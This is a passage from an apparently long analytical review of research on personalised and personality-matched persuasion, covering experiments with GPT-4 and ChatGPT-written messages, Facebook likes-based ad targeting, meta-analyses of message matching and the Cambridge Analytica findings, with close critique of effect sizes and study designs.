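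In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) answer two objections from the letter. They agree with the first, that GPT-4 had not personalised the messages enough, and point out that their own data showed only marginal signs of personalisation. The second is that a null result was to be expected because "simple sociodemographics" are a weaker basis for tailoring than "rich psychological characteristics".

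They called this second objection puzzling. Decades of political science show that party, race, age and gender shape people's political attitudes and the messages they are receptive to. Campaigns also have this information about voters, but they rarely have personality scores. They also denied having concluded that personalisation doesn't work. Their article had concluded only that targeting with current models is not guaranteed to help, and had said that studies using other models or methods might find effects that theirs did not.

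Hackenburg and Margetts also explain in their reply that the experiment was a robust test because it randomly assigned many people, measured their attitudes directly and tried many attributes. They contrast this with several studies that Teeny and Matz had cited, including Matz and colleagues' own, which relied heavily on people's judgements of how effective an advertisement was.

Party and age can help explain people's attitudes without being useful for tailoring messages, but so can personality. Knowing how extraverted someone is may help even less than knowing their party in predicting which argument for NATO would persuade them. Nobody in the exchange had run an experiment comparing how much messages tailored with each kind of data changed attitudes. Until someone does, the claim that psychological data would have made GPT-4's messages more persuasive is a hypothesis.

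### The case for personalised persuasion

Teeny and Matz developed their position in a 2026 review with Kimberly Klugescheid and Johannes Luther, *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*. It is the fullest recent argument that tailoring works. They argue that generative AI makes it easier to profile people and to write messages that suit them.

The review proposes a framework for classifying experiments by their design. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), an account of the review from Teeny's business school, breaks it into four parts:

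- where the personal information comes from, such as questionnaires, online behaviour or conversations with a chatbot
- what kind of information it is, such as demographics, behaviour, values or personality
- how complex the personalisation is, for instance whether a message addresses one trait or several
- how the message reaches people, including its medium, whether they can reply and whether it is repeated

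Hackenburg and Margetts used questionnaire data, mostly demographic facts, to tailor a single written message to as many as nine attributes at once. Their null result covers only that setup, and they did not test a chatbot that talks to someone every day for a month and learns their values from what they write.

According to Kellogg Insight, the common theme of existing research is that individualised messages outperform generic ones, and demographic information may be too broad to be very useful. Its example is a science-fiction fan who receives an advertisement for a fantasy film because the genres look similar, but who can't stand dragons and elves. An AI with more detailed data would detect this. The example is persuasive for film advertising, which aims to find people something they already like, but knowing people's tastes may help much less in changing their views of a policy.

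The political experiments also seem to conflict with the general claim that individualised messages do better. Much of the evidence for that claim comes from ratings or from comparisons with mismatched messages. Kellogg Insight itself reports that, for now, AI is more useful for choosing who sees an advertisement than for personalising its content, and that people may react badly to messages that feel invasive.

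The framework is useful mainly because it makes experiments easier to compare. It does not yet predict which combinations of data, complexity and delivery should succeed. Until it does, a supporter of personalisation can always attribute a failure to the wrong kind of data or message, and no experiment can show them wrong about when personalisation works.

### Customised messages and short chats

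Lisa Argyle and colleagues had already tested one part of the framework, delivery, in two experiments run in May 2024 and reported in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025). One experiment, with 1,862 people, was about immigration, and the other, with 1,819, was about how schools should handle controversial topics. The samples had equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view, or in a random direction if they were neutral, although because of a programming error all neutral people in the immigration experiment received arguments for more immigration.

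The researchers compared four approaches. GPT-4 wrote either a generic message or one customised to about a dozen facts about the recipient, including religion, income, occupation, party and ideology. In six-turn conversations, it either argued directly or used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique of asking questions that help people find their own reasons to change. Control groups read or chatted about board games.

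The researchers expected the motivational interview to have the largest effect, followed by the direct conversation, the customised message and the generic message. Instead, the motivational interview was often the weakest, and the other three had similar effects. The interview did not significantly change attitudes on immigration. People's willingness to vote for a candidate who shared GPT-4's position followed much the same pattern.

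Argyle and colleagues asked people the same three questions before and after, so they could detect differences of more than about 1.5 points between approaches with only around 310 people in each group. They could easily have missed a 1-point gain, like the one in the made-up example of types X and Y, but theories of customisation usually predict a larger one.

Their analysis of the texts suggests one reason for the result. When they mapped the full messages by similarity of meaning, customised and generic ones formed separate clusters. When they had a model summarise each message's main argument in a sentence and mapped the summaries, the clusters overlapped. GPT-4 had apparently made the same arguments to everyone but presented them differently. The researchers regard this as a strength because no approach benefited from better arguments. But if tailoring works by choosing a different argument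 for each person, these messages barely tested it. One-sentence summaries could also hide differences in emphasis.

Argyle and colleagues accept that customisation might work with some harder-to-get information, or in longer and repeated conversations. They add that anyone who finds such an effect should explain why it appears there and not with the more common methods, because existing theories of customisation don't predict the difference.

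### Donation appeals

Caffier and colleagues tested whether personalised appeals affect behaviour, using posts of up to 280 characters for six real cancer charities. They sorted participants into 24 groups by age, gender, political leaning and religiosity. Each participant saw six posts on one page: a generic, a personalised and a falsely personalised post by human writers, and the same three kinds by OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Participants then divided a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities.

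In the first experiment, with 658 people, falsely personalised appeals raised less than generic ones, but personalised appeals did not raise significantly more. In the second, with 642 people, personalised appeals raised significantly more than generic ones, while falsely personalised appeals raised almost exactly as much as generic ones, though people still rated GPT-4.5's falsely personalised posts as less persuasive.

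The experiments differed in who wrote the human messages. In the first, 16 students and graduates with training in behavioural science wrote for groups they mostly did not belong to. In the second, 164 ordinary Americans wrote for people like themselves and competed for cash prizes. Caffier and colleagues suggest that personalisation did better in the second experiment because these writers understood their audience.

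This explanation could account for the human posts but not for GPT-4.5's, which were identical in both experiments. The gain in the second experiment is an average over human and AI posts. It did not differ significantly between them, but the test is too weak to show that the AI posts benefited as much as the human ones. On the other measures, GPT-4.5's personalised posts had no significant advantage over its generic posts in either experiment. The second experiment is therefore better evidence that personalised appeals can work than that personalisation by a language model works.

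All six charities competed for the same ten cents, so a personalised post could receive money that would otherwise have gone to the generic post beside it. In the second experiment, personalised appeals received 7.2 percentage points more of what donors gave than generic ones. This shows that people preferred personalised appeals when they saw both kinds side by side, but not that a charity would raise more money overall by personalising all its appeals. The difference per post was about a quarter of a cent.

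### Why live debate might differ

These results seem to conflict with the debate experiment, in which giving GPT-4 six facts about its opponent raised its odds of success by an estimated 49%. Since the correction, the conflict may be due to chance. The standard conversion from an odds ratio to standard deviations multiplies its natural logarithm by 0.55, which makes the debate estimate about 0.22 standard deviations, with an interval from just below zero to 0.45. If the standard deviation in Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment was 20 points, their interval extends up to about 0.04, so the two intervals overlap only for effects very close to zero. Either personalisation did almost nothing in both experiments, or something about debating made it more useful.

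Hackenburg and Margetts thought that personalisation might have larger effects in conversation, and Salvi and colleagues regard the lack of dialogue as a basic limitation of older microtargeting. In a conversation, a profile could help a model decide how to answer an objection or which point to drop. Argyle and colleagues tested two types of conversation in which GPT-4 had people's profiles, and neither clearly beat a generic message. Their experiments had no conversations without a profile, so they cannot show whether the profile helped within a conversation.

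Dialogue could make a profile less useful, because people reveal what they care about as they talk. This applies more to Argyle and colleagues' conversations, where people could express their own views, than to the debates, where many were defending an assigned position.

Message length may also affect how much tailoring helps. A generic message of 200 words can make several arguments, and each reader can respond to whichever suits them. In the debates, GPT-4 had room for only one or two sentences per turn, so knowing something about the opponent could help more in selecting the argument. The donation posts were just as short, but their mixed results neither support this explanation nor rule it out.

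Testing these explanations would require an experiment that compares generic and personalised versions of both a single message and a conversation. It would also need many more participants than the debates had. The later experiments, with about 77,000 participants, came much closer to the size needed.

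## Personality-matched advertising before language models

Teeny and Matz object to the political experiments on the grounds that psychological traits are a richer basis for tailoring than demographic facts. This objection comes largely from research on advertising and health messages, in which researchers wrote different messages by hand for different kinds of people long before language models. Some of the results were impressive, but most came from comparing matched messages with mismatched ones. The gain from matching is usually smaller when the comparison is a single good message.

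### Five advertisements for one phone

Jacob Hirsh, Sonia Kang and Galen Bodenhausen's *Personalized Persuasion* (2012) is a much-copied demonstration of personality-matched advertising. They made five advertisements for the same mobile phone, one for each Big Five trait, changing only the paragraph of text beside the picture. They asked 324 people to rate the advertisements and fill in a personality questionnaire. The Association for Psychological Science's *Marketing Is More Effective When Targeted to Personality Profiles* quotes the line for extraverts, "you'll always be where the excitement is". The corresponding line for neurotic people promised that the phone would keep them safe and secure.

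Each text appeals to a motive thought to be typical of people with a particular trait. Agreeable people value belonging and harmony, for example, and open people value intellectual and aesthetic pursuits. Advertisements for the same phone can therefore give each group a different reason to buy it without mentioning personality. People rated an advertisement more highly the better it matched their own traits. Later experiments gave ChatGPT much the same writing task.

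The experiment measured perceived persuasiveness by having people rate statements such as "I find this advertisement to be persuasive" and "I would purchase this product after seeing this advertisement", but nobody had the chance to buy anything. All five advertisements addressed some trait, so the experiment could not show whether a matched advertisement would beat a good generic one. A phone also suits this method unusually well because it has many uses and few people object to it on principle.

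### Facebook likes in place of a questionnaire

In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) measured behaviour instead of ratings. They ran three advertising campaigns, which reached about 3.7 million people, and counted clicks, purchases and app installs.

Advertisers could not ask millions of people to complete a personality questionnaire. Facebook let them select users by what they had "liked", though not by personality, so the researchers used likes to infer personality. An app called myPersonality had collected the likes of millions of users and their answers to a 100-item personality questionnaire. For each like, the researchers calculated the average trait score of the people who had clicked it. They then picked the ten likes with the highest averages and the ten with the lowest, for extraversion and again for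 openness. Liking "Stargate" or "Computers" indicated introversion, and liking "Making People Laugh" indicated extraversion. "Philosophy" indicated high openness and the game "Farm Town" low openness. According to the British Psychological Society, the researchers looked for likes that correlated strongly with one trait but not with the others.

The first campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women for a week. One tagline for extraverts was "Dance like no one's watching, but they totally are", and one for introverts was "Beauty doesn't have to shout". The second campaign ran for twelve days and advertised a crossword app to people high or low in openness. In both campaigns, each audience received some advertisements written for its personality type and some written for the opposite type.

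The researchers reported that people who saw matched advertisements were 1.54 times as likely to buy from the beauty retailer as people who saw mismatched ones (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 1.90), and 1.31 times as likely to install the crossword app (1.09 to 1.58). The counts in their article also give the absolute rates:

| Campaign and audience | Matched advertisement | Mismatched advertisement |
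|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer, introverts | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Beauty retailer, extraverts | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Crossword app, low openness | 956 | 415 |
| Crossword app, high openness | 478 | 537 |

*Purchases or installs per 100,000 people reached.*

Matched advertisements produced 54% more purchases than mismatched ones, but purchases were very rare, at about 15 per 100,000 people with matched advertisements and 10 per 100,000 with mismatched ones. The retailer therefore gained one purchase for about every 19,000 people who saw a matched advertisement instead of a mismatched one. That can still be worthwhile, since the advertising cost per purchase was about £8 with matched advertisements and £12.70 with mismatched ones.

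The table can also be used to compare matching with sending everyone the better of the two kinds of advertisement, which matters more to an advertiser. For the beauty retailer, the advertisements for introverts did better. In an audience with equal numbers of introverts and extraverts, they would have brought in 13.6 purchases per 100,000 people, compared with 15.1 for matching. Against this baseline, the gain from matching falls from 54% to about 11%. All of it comes from the extraverts, and the difference between their purchase rates for the two kinds of advertisement is not statistically significant (P = 0.09 on the published counts). The true gain could be somewhat larger, because picking the better advertisement after seeing the results slightly overstates how well the generic strategy would do.

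Matching did not increase installs of the crossword app. The advertisement written for people low in openness did better with them and at least as well with people high in openness, so the best choice was to show it to everyone. However, both audiences clicked more on the crossword advertisement matched to them, and matching would have produced about 14% more clicks than showing everyone the better single version. In the beauty campaign, the click rate was 0.33% with or without matching.

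Only the third campaign included the client's usual advertisement. The campaign promoted a puzzle game to people who had liked similar games, a group that was introverted according to the myPersonality data. The client's text began "Ready? FIRE!" and promised intense action, while the researchers' text offered a puzzle to wind down with after a hard day. The researchers' text raised clicks from 0.56% to 0.73% and installs from 0.32% to 0.37%, or one extra install for every 2,000 people.

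This campaign had only one audience, so the new text may have done better because it suited introverts or because it was a better advertisement in general. Matz and colleagues cite additional analyses as evidence that general appeal was not the whole explanation. Showing both texts to extraverts too would have tested this more directly.

The article's summary reports that personality-matched advertisements drew "up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases" than mismatched or unpersonalised ones. Both figures come from comparisons with mismatched advertisements. Compared with the company's ordinary advertisement, the matched ones drew 30% more clicks and 15% more installs.

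### How Facebook chose the viewers

In 2018 Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson published a letter arguing that these campaigns were not randomised experiments. An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience and a budget, but Facebook's delivery system selects which members of that audience see each advertisement, favouring people who are likely to respond to it. Two advertisements aimed at the same audience can therefore reach different people, and a difference in sales may be due to those differences in viewers rather than to the advertisements' content.

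Because purchases are so rare, a small difference in who sees each advertisement can make one look much more effective than the other. Suppose that regular buyers of cosmetics purchase at a rate of 100 per 100,000 and everyone else at a rate of 5, whatever the advertisement says. If regular buyers make up 10% of the people who see one advertisement and 5% of those who see another, the first will lead to 14.5 purchases per 100,000 viewers and the second to 9.75. The first would appear to work about 50% better even though the wording had no effect.

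Matz and her co-authors replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results. The pattern in the beauty campaign gives them some support. If Facebook's system had shown one advertisement to likelier buyers than the other, that advertisement would normally have looked better with both audiences. To imitate a personality effect, the system would have had to show the introverted advertisements to likelier buyers among introverts, and the extraverted ones to likelier buyers among extraverts. It also had few purchases to learn from, between 62 and 121 in each group, although Facebook already had a lot of data about its users. The effects remained when the researchers controlled for age in the beauty campaign, and for age and gender in the crossword campaign.

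These points weaken the objection but do not answer it. Controlling for age and gender does not remove differences in shopping habits. In the crossword campaign, the matched advertisement reached 18,210 people low in openness and the mismatched one reached 8,926. Different spending on the two could explain this gap, but assigning each viewer by coin toss would not produce it. In the beauty campaign, matched advertisements did not bring more visitors to the shop, but the people who clicked on them were more likely to buy (4.6%, against 3.0% for mismatched advertisements). This could be because the message suited their personality, or because the delivery system showed the matched advertisements to keener shoppers.

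Facebook's testing tools may not solve the problem. *The A-B Test Deception*, a later analysis of experiments on advertising platforms, explains that even when a platform assigns advertisements at random, its targeting algorithm can still show each one to a mix of users optimised for that advertisement.

Another difficulty is that the likes reveal more than personality. Someone who likes "Farm Town" may be low in openness, but they also play casual games, which could affect how they respond to an advertisement for a crossword app. Pairing these messages with these likes on Facebook led to more purchases and installs than swapping the messages would have, but the experiments don't show how much of the increase came from fitting the words to people's personalities.

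### Matching in hundreds of experiments

Many more experiments have tested matching with proper randomisation, mostly in laboratories and online surveys. *Appealing to motivation to change attitudes, intentions, and behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) combined 702 of them, with 206,482 participants. It included any experiment that matched messages to what motivates people, such as goals, values or personality, and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

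On average, matched messages were more persuasive than comparison messages, with a correlation of *r* = 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.22). This equals a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations between the people who received each. Earlier reviews of matching by demographic facts or by beliefs about risk had mostly found correlations below 0.10. This contrast is probably the best evidence for expecting psychological tailoring to outdo demographic personalisation, but it is indirect because the two sets of studies also differed in topics, participants and outcomes.

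The size of the effect depended on what researchers compared the matched message with. The last column converts each correlation to Cohen's *d* using the formula 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²).

| Comparison message | Correlation | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with the person's motives | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Mismatched in some other or unclear way | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Unrelated to the person's motives | 0.19 | 0.39 |
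| Generic | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Mixes several appeals | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Matched, but more weakly | 0.16 | 0.32 |

Part of the average effect of 0.20 therefore comes from the harm done by conflicting messages, but most of it remains when the comparison is a generic message, unlike in the beauty campaign. Yeo, Chu and Li (2025), in *How persuasive is personalized advertising?*, likewise found across 53 experiments that personalised advertisements generally did better than generic ones on attitudes and intentions. They attributed this to people finding the personalised ones more relevant.

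A benefit of 0.35 standard deviations seems inconsistent with the political experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, whose results were compatible with an advantage of about 0.04 at most. One reason may be that GPT-4 had mostly demographic facts. The meta-analysis also covers a much wider range of situations than a persuader with a personality profile would face. Many of its experiments matched the message to the product, for instance by promoting chocolate for its taste and granola bars for their nutrition, which requires no information about the individual. Others first put people in a particular frame of mind and then gave them a message to suit it. When researchers created the frame of mind in this way, the correlation was 0.22, compared with 0.17 when they measured a characteristic people already had and 0.14 when they inferred it from something else, such as nationality. The last two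 figures do not differ significantly.

None of these averages isolates the comparison between a message matched to a measured trait and a good generic message, which is the case closest to a language model that has someone's test scores. The typical setting also favoured matching. About 64% of the experiments used students, and effects were larger for consumer products than for health, and larger soon after the message than later.

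Results varied widely. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues would usually expect a new experiment's effect to fall anywhere from −0.20 or lower to above 0.50, so a particular attempt at matching could easily fail or backfire. They found little sign overall that selective publication had inflated the average. But in experiments that tested whether two groups preferred opposite messages, many results were only just statistically significant, which can be a sign that researchers reported their findings selectively.

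Three members of the team, Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder, later tested how much of the benefit of matching comes from avoiding a bad match (*Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, 2025). In the first experiment, 689 Americans read about a volunteer organisation. Messages that conflicted with people's reasons for volunteering were less persuasive than neutral ones, and did worst when they conflicted with the reasons people cared about most. In the second, 1,101 liberals, moderates and conservatives received messages that appealed to liberal values, conservative values or neither. Compared with a neutral message, a mismatched appeal reduced persuasion more than a matched one increased it. In such cases a neutral message for everyone may be the better choice, especially if the persuader sometimes misjudges who holds which values. Arguments framed for a person's moral values also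 risk being less persuasive than a neutral message if they appeal to the wrong values.

### Choosing among finished advertisements

Tappin and colleagues' 2023 study of political videos compared targeting with the best single advertisement, which is a stronger test than comparing it with mismatched messages. The advantage of about 70% for targeting by one attribute is therefore an estimate of what a campaign would gain, at least under good conditions. If the best single advertisement moved people by 3 points, targeting would add about 2 more.

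This is far more than most evidence on political messages would suggest, but it came mainly from one of the two policies. Targeting helped less in a second experiment, where the campaign could choose which policy to discuss with each person instead of which advertisement to use for a given policy.

The study also found no extra gain from targeting additional attributes, including moral values, which is relevant to whether psychological data add anything to demographic data. MIT Sloan quotes David Rand, one of the researchers, as saying, "We didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works". By "microtargeting" he meant targeting several attributes in combination, so his remark is consistent with a large gain from targeting one.

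Moral values may have added nothing because people's responses do not depend on them once party is taken into account. Alternatively, responses may depend on them, but the statistical model that chose the advertisements could not learn how. Each extra attribute divides the participants into smaller groups, which makes it harder to tell which advertisement works best for each group. A language model would not need to learn from such data if it could work out from general knowledge what would persuade someone with a given profile. It could also write new messages, whereas Tappin and colleagues had to choose from a fixed set. A study of finished advertisements cannot test whether a language model's guesses are good enough to make use of the extra information.

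### Cambridge Analytica's claims

Cambridge Analytica made personality targeting famous by claiming to have used it to win votes. According to *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, the company's chief executive, Alexander Nix, said it had changed voters' choices by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities. No experiment supported the claim. Matz and colleagues cited news reports that a 2016 presidential campaign had used psychological profiles to discourage people from voting, but said it was uncertain whether the reports were true.

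The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, investigated Cambridge Analytica for three years. In a letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) reported that the company had bought large amounts of commercial data, by one estimate more than 130 billion data points, mainly about American voters. The company combined these with Facebook-derived data from Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University. It built its models mostly with off-the-shelf tools, and its staff worried about its leaders' public claims about its influence. ITPro's *Cambridge Analytica models were exaggerated and ineffective, ICO claims* reports that the regulator considered the models exaggerated and probably inaccurate.

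The ICO also found that Cambridge Analytica had no involvement in the Brexit referendum beyond early enquiries about data from UKIP, a party that campaigned to leave the European Union. This contradicts a common account, repeated in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, that the company worked for the Vote Leave campaign. However, the ICO described poor data practices that would probably have led to further action if the company had stayed in business, and it had earlier prosecuted the parent company, SCL Elections, which was fined.

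Michal Kosinski, a researcher on the Facebook experiments, never worked for Cambridge Analytica, but he told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that his team's research confirmed that psychological targeting is effective "as a tool of digital mass persuasion". The advertisements in those experiments were for cosmetics, a crossword app and a puzzle game. The regulator studied how Cambridge Analytica handled data and built its models, but did not study whether the company's advertisements changed anyone's vote.

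## AI-written messages for different personality traits

Humans wrote the advertisements in these older experiments. After ChatGPT appeared, researchers had language models write them, usually giving the model only the name or a short description of a trait. People generally rated advertisements that matched their personality above mismatched ones, at least for openness and extraversion. But few of the newer experiments included a generic advertisement, and none used a control group to measure whether the advertisements changed people's views.

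### Two advertisements on one scale

In 2024, Matz and colleagues reported seven experiments with a total of 1,788 people. In the simplest, they asked GPT-3 for iPhone advertisements. Each one-sentence prompt described the intended reader with a pair of adjectives, such as "reserved and quiet" for introverts. The adjectives came from a ten-item personality questionnaire, but the researchers replaced some unflattering ones. For people low in agreeableness, for example, they used "competitive" instead of "quarrelsome." They left out neuroticism because a message that suits calm people would probably appeal to anxious people too.

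Participants compared the advertisements for the two ends of each trait on an 11-point scale. This avoids a problem with ordinary rating scales, on which someone who loves iPhones might score every advertisement highly. But the scale compares matched messages only with mismatched ones. The researchers repeated the experiment with more people, and then with advertisements for Nike sneakers written by a version of ChatGPT from early 2023.

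| Trait | iPhone, 120 people | iPhone, 471 people | Sneakers, 192 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Agreeableness | −0.17 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

The figures are standardised slopes. A slope of 0.29 means that people one standard deviation above average in extraversion placed their mark 0.29 standard deviations closer to the extraverted advertisement than people of average extraversion did. This modest effect explains roughly 8% of the variation in preferences. The slopes for openness, conscientiousness and extraversion were smaller in the iPhone experiment, which had more participants. Effects often shrink when a larger study follows a small one.

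Agreeableness made no difference in any of the three. Matz and colleagues suggest that agreeable people may be easier to persuade whatever the message, so the wording matters less. They also point out that none of the AI-written messages mentioned altruism or social harmony, which research links to the trait. The human-written phone advertisement for agreeable people in *Personalized Persuasion* appealed to such motives, so the AI-written messages may have left out what agreeable people care about.

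Another set of messages encouraged exercise as a way either to achieve something or to prevent harm. People's leaning towards either motive did not significantly predict which message they preferred (slope 0.12, interval −0.03 to 0.27). The researchers also tested climate appeals based on moral foundations, with better results for some foundations than for others.

### What people said they would pay

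Later experiments in the series asked people to name a price, which is closer to behaviour than a rating but still hypothetical. In one, 192 people saw four iPhone advertisements one at a time, written for people high in openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness. The researchers adjusted each price for those the same person gave for the other three advertisements. For each standard deviation increase in extraversion, people said they would pay $33 more for the phone in the extraverted advertisement, on a scale that went up to $1,000. The corresponding figure for openness was $19, which was not quite significant. This experiment also had no generic advertisement, so each message was compared only with messages for other traits.

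People who see several advertisements in a row may notice the contrast and exaggerate their preferences. Matz and colleagues therefore ran a stricter experiment in which each of 320 people saw only one iPhone advertisement, aimed at either extraverts or introverts. The matching effect on ratings was still significant, at 0.25 standard deviations. The effect on the price people would pay was 0.04, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.27. This is no evidence that matching raised the price, but the experiment was too small to rule out an effect as large as the one on ratings. Extraverts would pay more for the phone than introverts, whichever advertisement they saw.

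Only the last experiment included generic advertisements. The researchers invited back 297 people whose personality they had measured six to nine months earlier. For each person, they identified which of three traits (openness, extraversion or conscientiousness) was furthest from average. ChatGPT then wrote each person two advertisements tailored to that trait, one for a weekend in Rome and one for Nike sneakers. Participants rated these and two generic advertisements from the same model, in random order.

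People who saw the personalised Rome advertisement first gave an average rating 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who saw the generic one first. They would also pay $117 more for the trip (P = 0.037). When the researchers compared each person's answers to both versions, the price difference was smaller, at $58, but still significant. The sneaker advertisements showed small differences in the same direction, none of them significant.

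Matz and colleagues suggest that only the Rome advertisements worked because a trip gives a writer more to personalise than a pair of sneakers does. An advertisement for a trip can offer a careless planner a weekend without a schedule, or an extravert a night out. But the researchers also gave ChatGPT the name of the trait for Rome and adjectives for the sneakers, and this difference could also explain the result.

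This experiment is the best evidence in the series that tailoring can beat a generic message. But it had no mismatched advertisements, so it can't show that the gain came from the fit between person and message. An advertisement written for any specific type of person might be livelier than a generic one. In the published examples, the generic Rome advertisement is the shortest and ends in a string of hashtags.

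The article's summary describes personalised messages as more influential than "non-personalized messages". In six of the seven experiments, the "non-personalized" message was written for a different profile. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of their results comes from matched messages persuading more and how much from mismatched ones persuading less.

The researchers had also hoped to tailor each advertisement to a person's whole personality profile, but ChatGPT covered the traits in separate sentences, one for openness, then one for extraversion, then one for conscientiousness. They instead tailored each advertisement to a single trait, as most research on personalised persuasion still does, according to Kellogg Insight. Newer models may combine traits more naturally.

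### Political advertisements scored for openness

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports four experiments on personality matching in politics, with British participants. The researchers used real advertisements that Facebook users in the UK had seen between December 2019 and December 2021. They scored each advertisement with a language model for its predicted appeal to people high in openness, and selected ten from a pool of 1,552. Participants rated the persuasiveness of each advertisement on six statements, using a scale from 1 to 5, and answered 12 questions about their own openness.

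The researchers then calculated how badly each advertisement fitted each person:

mismatch = |*z*(person) − *z*(advertisement)|

Here *z* is how many standard deviations a person or advertisement is above or below average, and the vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap counts. Someone one standard deviation above average in openness has a mismatch of 0 with an advertisement equally far above average and a mismatch of 2 with one equally far below. The analysis also accounted for the possibility that open people generally give higher ratings, or that high-openness advertisements are generally better.

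In two further experiments, GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrote advertisements from the collection to appeal to people high or low in openness. Participants saw one randomly chosen version of each advertisement. The last column shows how much lower the expected rating is when the mismatch is 2 instead of 0.

| Advertisements | People | Change in rating per unit of mismatch | Loss at a mismatch of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
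| Original | 440 | −0.07 | 0.14 points |
| Original | 804 | −0.08 | 0.16 points |
| Rewritten by GPT-3 | 803 | −0.01 (P = 0.057) | 0.02 points |
| Rewritten by ChatGPT | 804 | −0.03 | 0.06 points |

Matching had a much weaker effect with the AI-written versions than with the originals, and the effect was not significant with GPT-3's. The models may not have changed the advertisements enough. Across the whole collection, GPT-3's high-openness and low-openness versions differed by only 0.07 standard deviations on the openness score, compared with 0.51 for ChatGPT's, though the experiments used the ten pairs from each model that differed most. Only ChatGPT was told to make the text slightly more persuasive to the intended readers, so comparing the two models isn't quite fair.

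The effect with the original advertisements may also have come partly from their subject matter. The advertisements were about different things, and people high in openness tend to be more liberal. A liberal who preferred an advertisement for its liberal subject would have looked like an open person responding to a style meant for open people. The AI-written pairs avoid most of this problem because both versions promoted the same thing. If subject matter is the explanation, the results for these pairs are the better estimate of the effect of personality matching alone.

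The article's estimate of 2,490 extra people persuaded per 100,000 is based only on ratings. It compares an advertisement that fits perfectly with one that has a typical mismatch. The coefficients for the original advertisements would produce about the same figure, while the coefficient for ChatGPT's versions gives roughly 900 to 1,100.

Participants in the rewriting experiments saw only versions of the advertisements that ChatGPT had rewritten for high or low openness, not the originals, which would have been a natural generic comparison. The results therefore can't show whether a campaign would gain anything by having ChatGPT rewrite its advertisements for different personalities.

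### Telling people about the tailoring

Telling people that messages are tailored may not make the tailoring less effective. In their larger iPhone experiment, Matz and colleagues told one group that an AI had written the advertisements, told another that the AI had also tailored them to different personalities, and told a third nothing. The matching effect did not differ significantly between the groups.

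The researchers call this initial evidence that disclosure does not reduce the effect, but the test was weak. With about 157 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a change in slope of about 0.3 or more, and the largest slope in the whole sample was 0.29. So disclosure could have removed most of the matching effect without producing a significant result.

Carrella and colleagues were much more likely to detect a difference. They showed people real political advertisements matched to their openness. Some of the advertisements came with a warning that the text appeared to be in a style tailored to the reader. In the three main studies, matched advertisements without a warning scored between 0.15 and 0.22 points higher than mismatched ones on a five-point scale. The warning lowered the ratings of matched advertisements by 0.03, 0.03 and 0.06 points, and only the last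 reduction was significant.

Carrella and colleagues conclude that the warnings had no practically meaningful effect. However, they counted an effect as meaningful only if it reached 0.126 points, which is most of the advantage the warning was meant to remove. In the third study, the warning removed an estimated 0.063 points of the 0.171-point advantage, more than a third. The warnings clearly did not eliminate the advantage, but they may have reduced it by a useful amount.

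Participants also knew that the profiles came from their own answers to earlier surveys. They might have reacted more strongly to a warning that a company had inferred their personality without asking. The outcome was again a rating, so some people may have taken the warning as confirmation that the advertisement suited them.

### Differences in substance as well as style

When a model tailors a message to a personality, it may change the reasons it gives as well as the tone. Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026) investigated this in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, which reports three experiments with 618 people in China, most of them young and nearly all with degrees. GPT-4 wrote pairs of messages, one for people high in a trait and one for people low in it. Participants used 11-point scales to compare which message was more persuasive, which made them feel more positive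 about the topic, and which made them more likely to act.

In the first experiment, the messages promoted smartwatches and flu vaccination to people high or low in openness and conscientiousness. Ten psychology students correctly identified the intended trait of every message, so the personality cues were obvious. But matching messages to personality had a significant effect only for vaccination messages aimed at conscientiousness. The more and less conscientious halves of participants differed in their preferences among these messages by 0.64 to 0.72 standard deviations.

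The smartwatch texts suggest why the other pairs failed. For people high in openness, GPT-4 described the watch as "a timepiece of art" and an extension of the wearer's individuality. For people low in openness, it mentioned health data, phone calls and payments. Someone who preferred the second message may have liked its plain tone or thought it gave better reasons to buy a watch. A reader high in openness could enjoy the artistic language and still want to know what the watch does.

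A label such as "high-openness message" therefore describes what the researchers asked for, but not how the versions actually differed. They can differ in the strength of their arguments as well as in style. This can hide a real effect of matching, as Xu and colleagues believe happened with the smartwatch. It also makes a positive result hard to interpret, because people may be responding to a tone that fits their personality or to a reason that matters to them. Most of the AI-written advertisements in the earlier experiments have this ambiguity.

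In their second experiment, Xu and colleagues told GPT-4 which features every message had to cover. All the smartwatch messages now mentioned health monitoring, calls and payments, and the personality description mainly affected how they presented these features. Matching effects of 0.32 to 0.45 standard deviations appeared for every combination of topic and trait except the smartwatch messages aimed at conscientiousness, where the effect was 0.26 and not significant.

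The improvement is good evidence that content matters, but it is not conclusive. The two experiments used different participants, and a result that is significant in one but not the other does not establish a difference between them. With about 90 people in each half of the sample, the first experiment had only about a two-in-three chance of detecting an effect of 0.35. The one effect it did find was larger than any in the second experiment. The new smartwatch instructions also told GPT-4 to keep the text substantive and avoid flashy language, which could have helped by itself.

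Xu and colleagues think that GPT-4 treated the adjectives as hints about style. When asked to write for "artistic" people, it produced stock phrases about exploration and beauty without working out what such people might want from a watch. The people who wrote the 2012 phone advertisements had worked out what each type of person might want from a phone.

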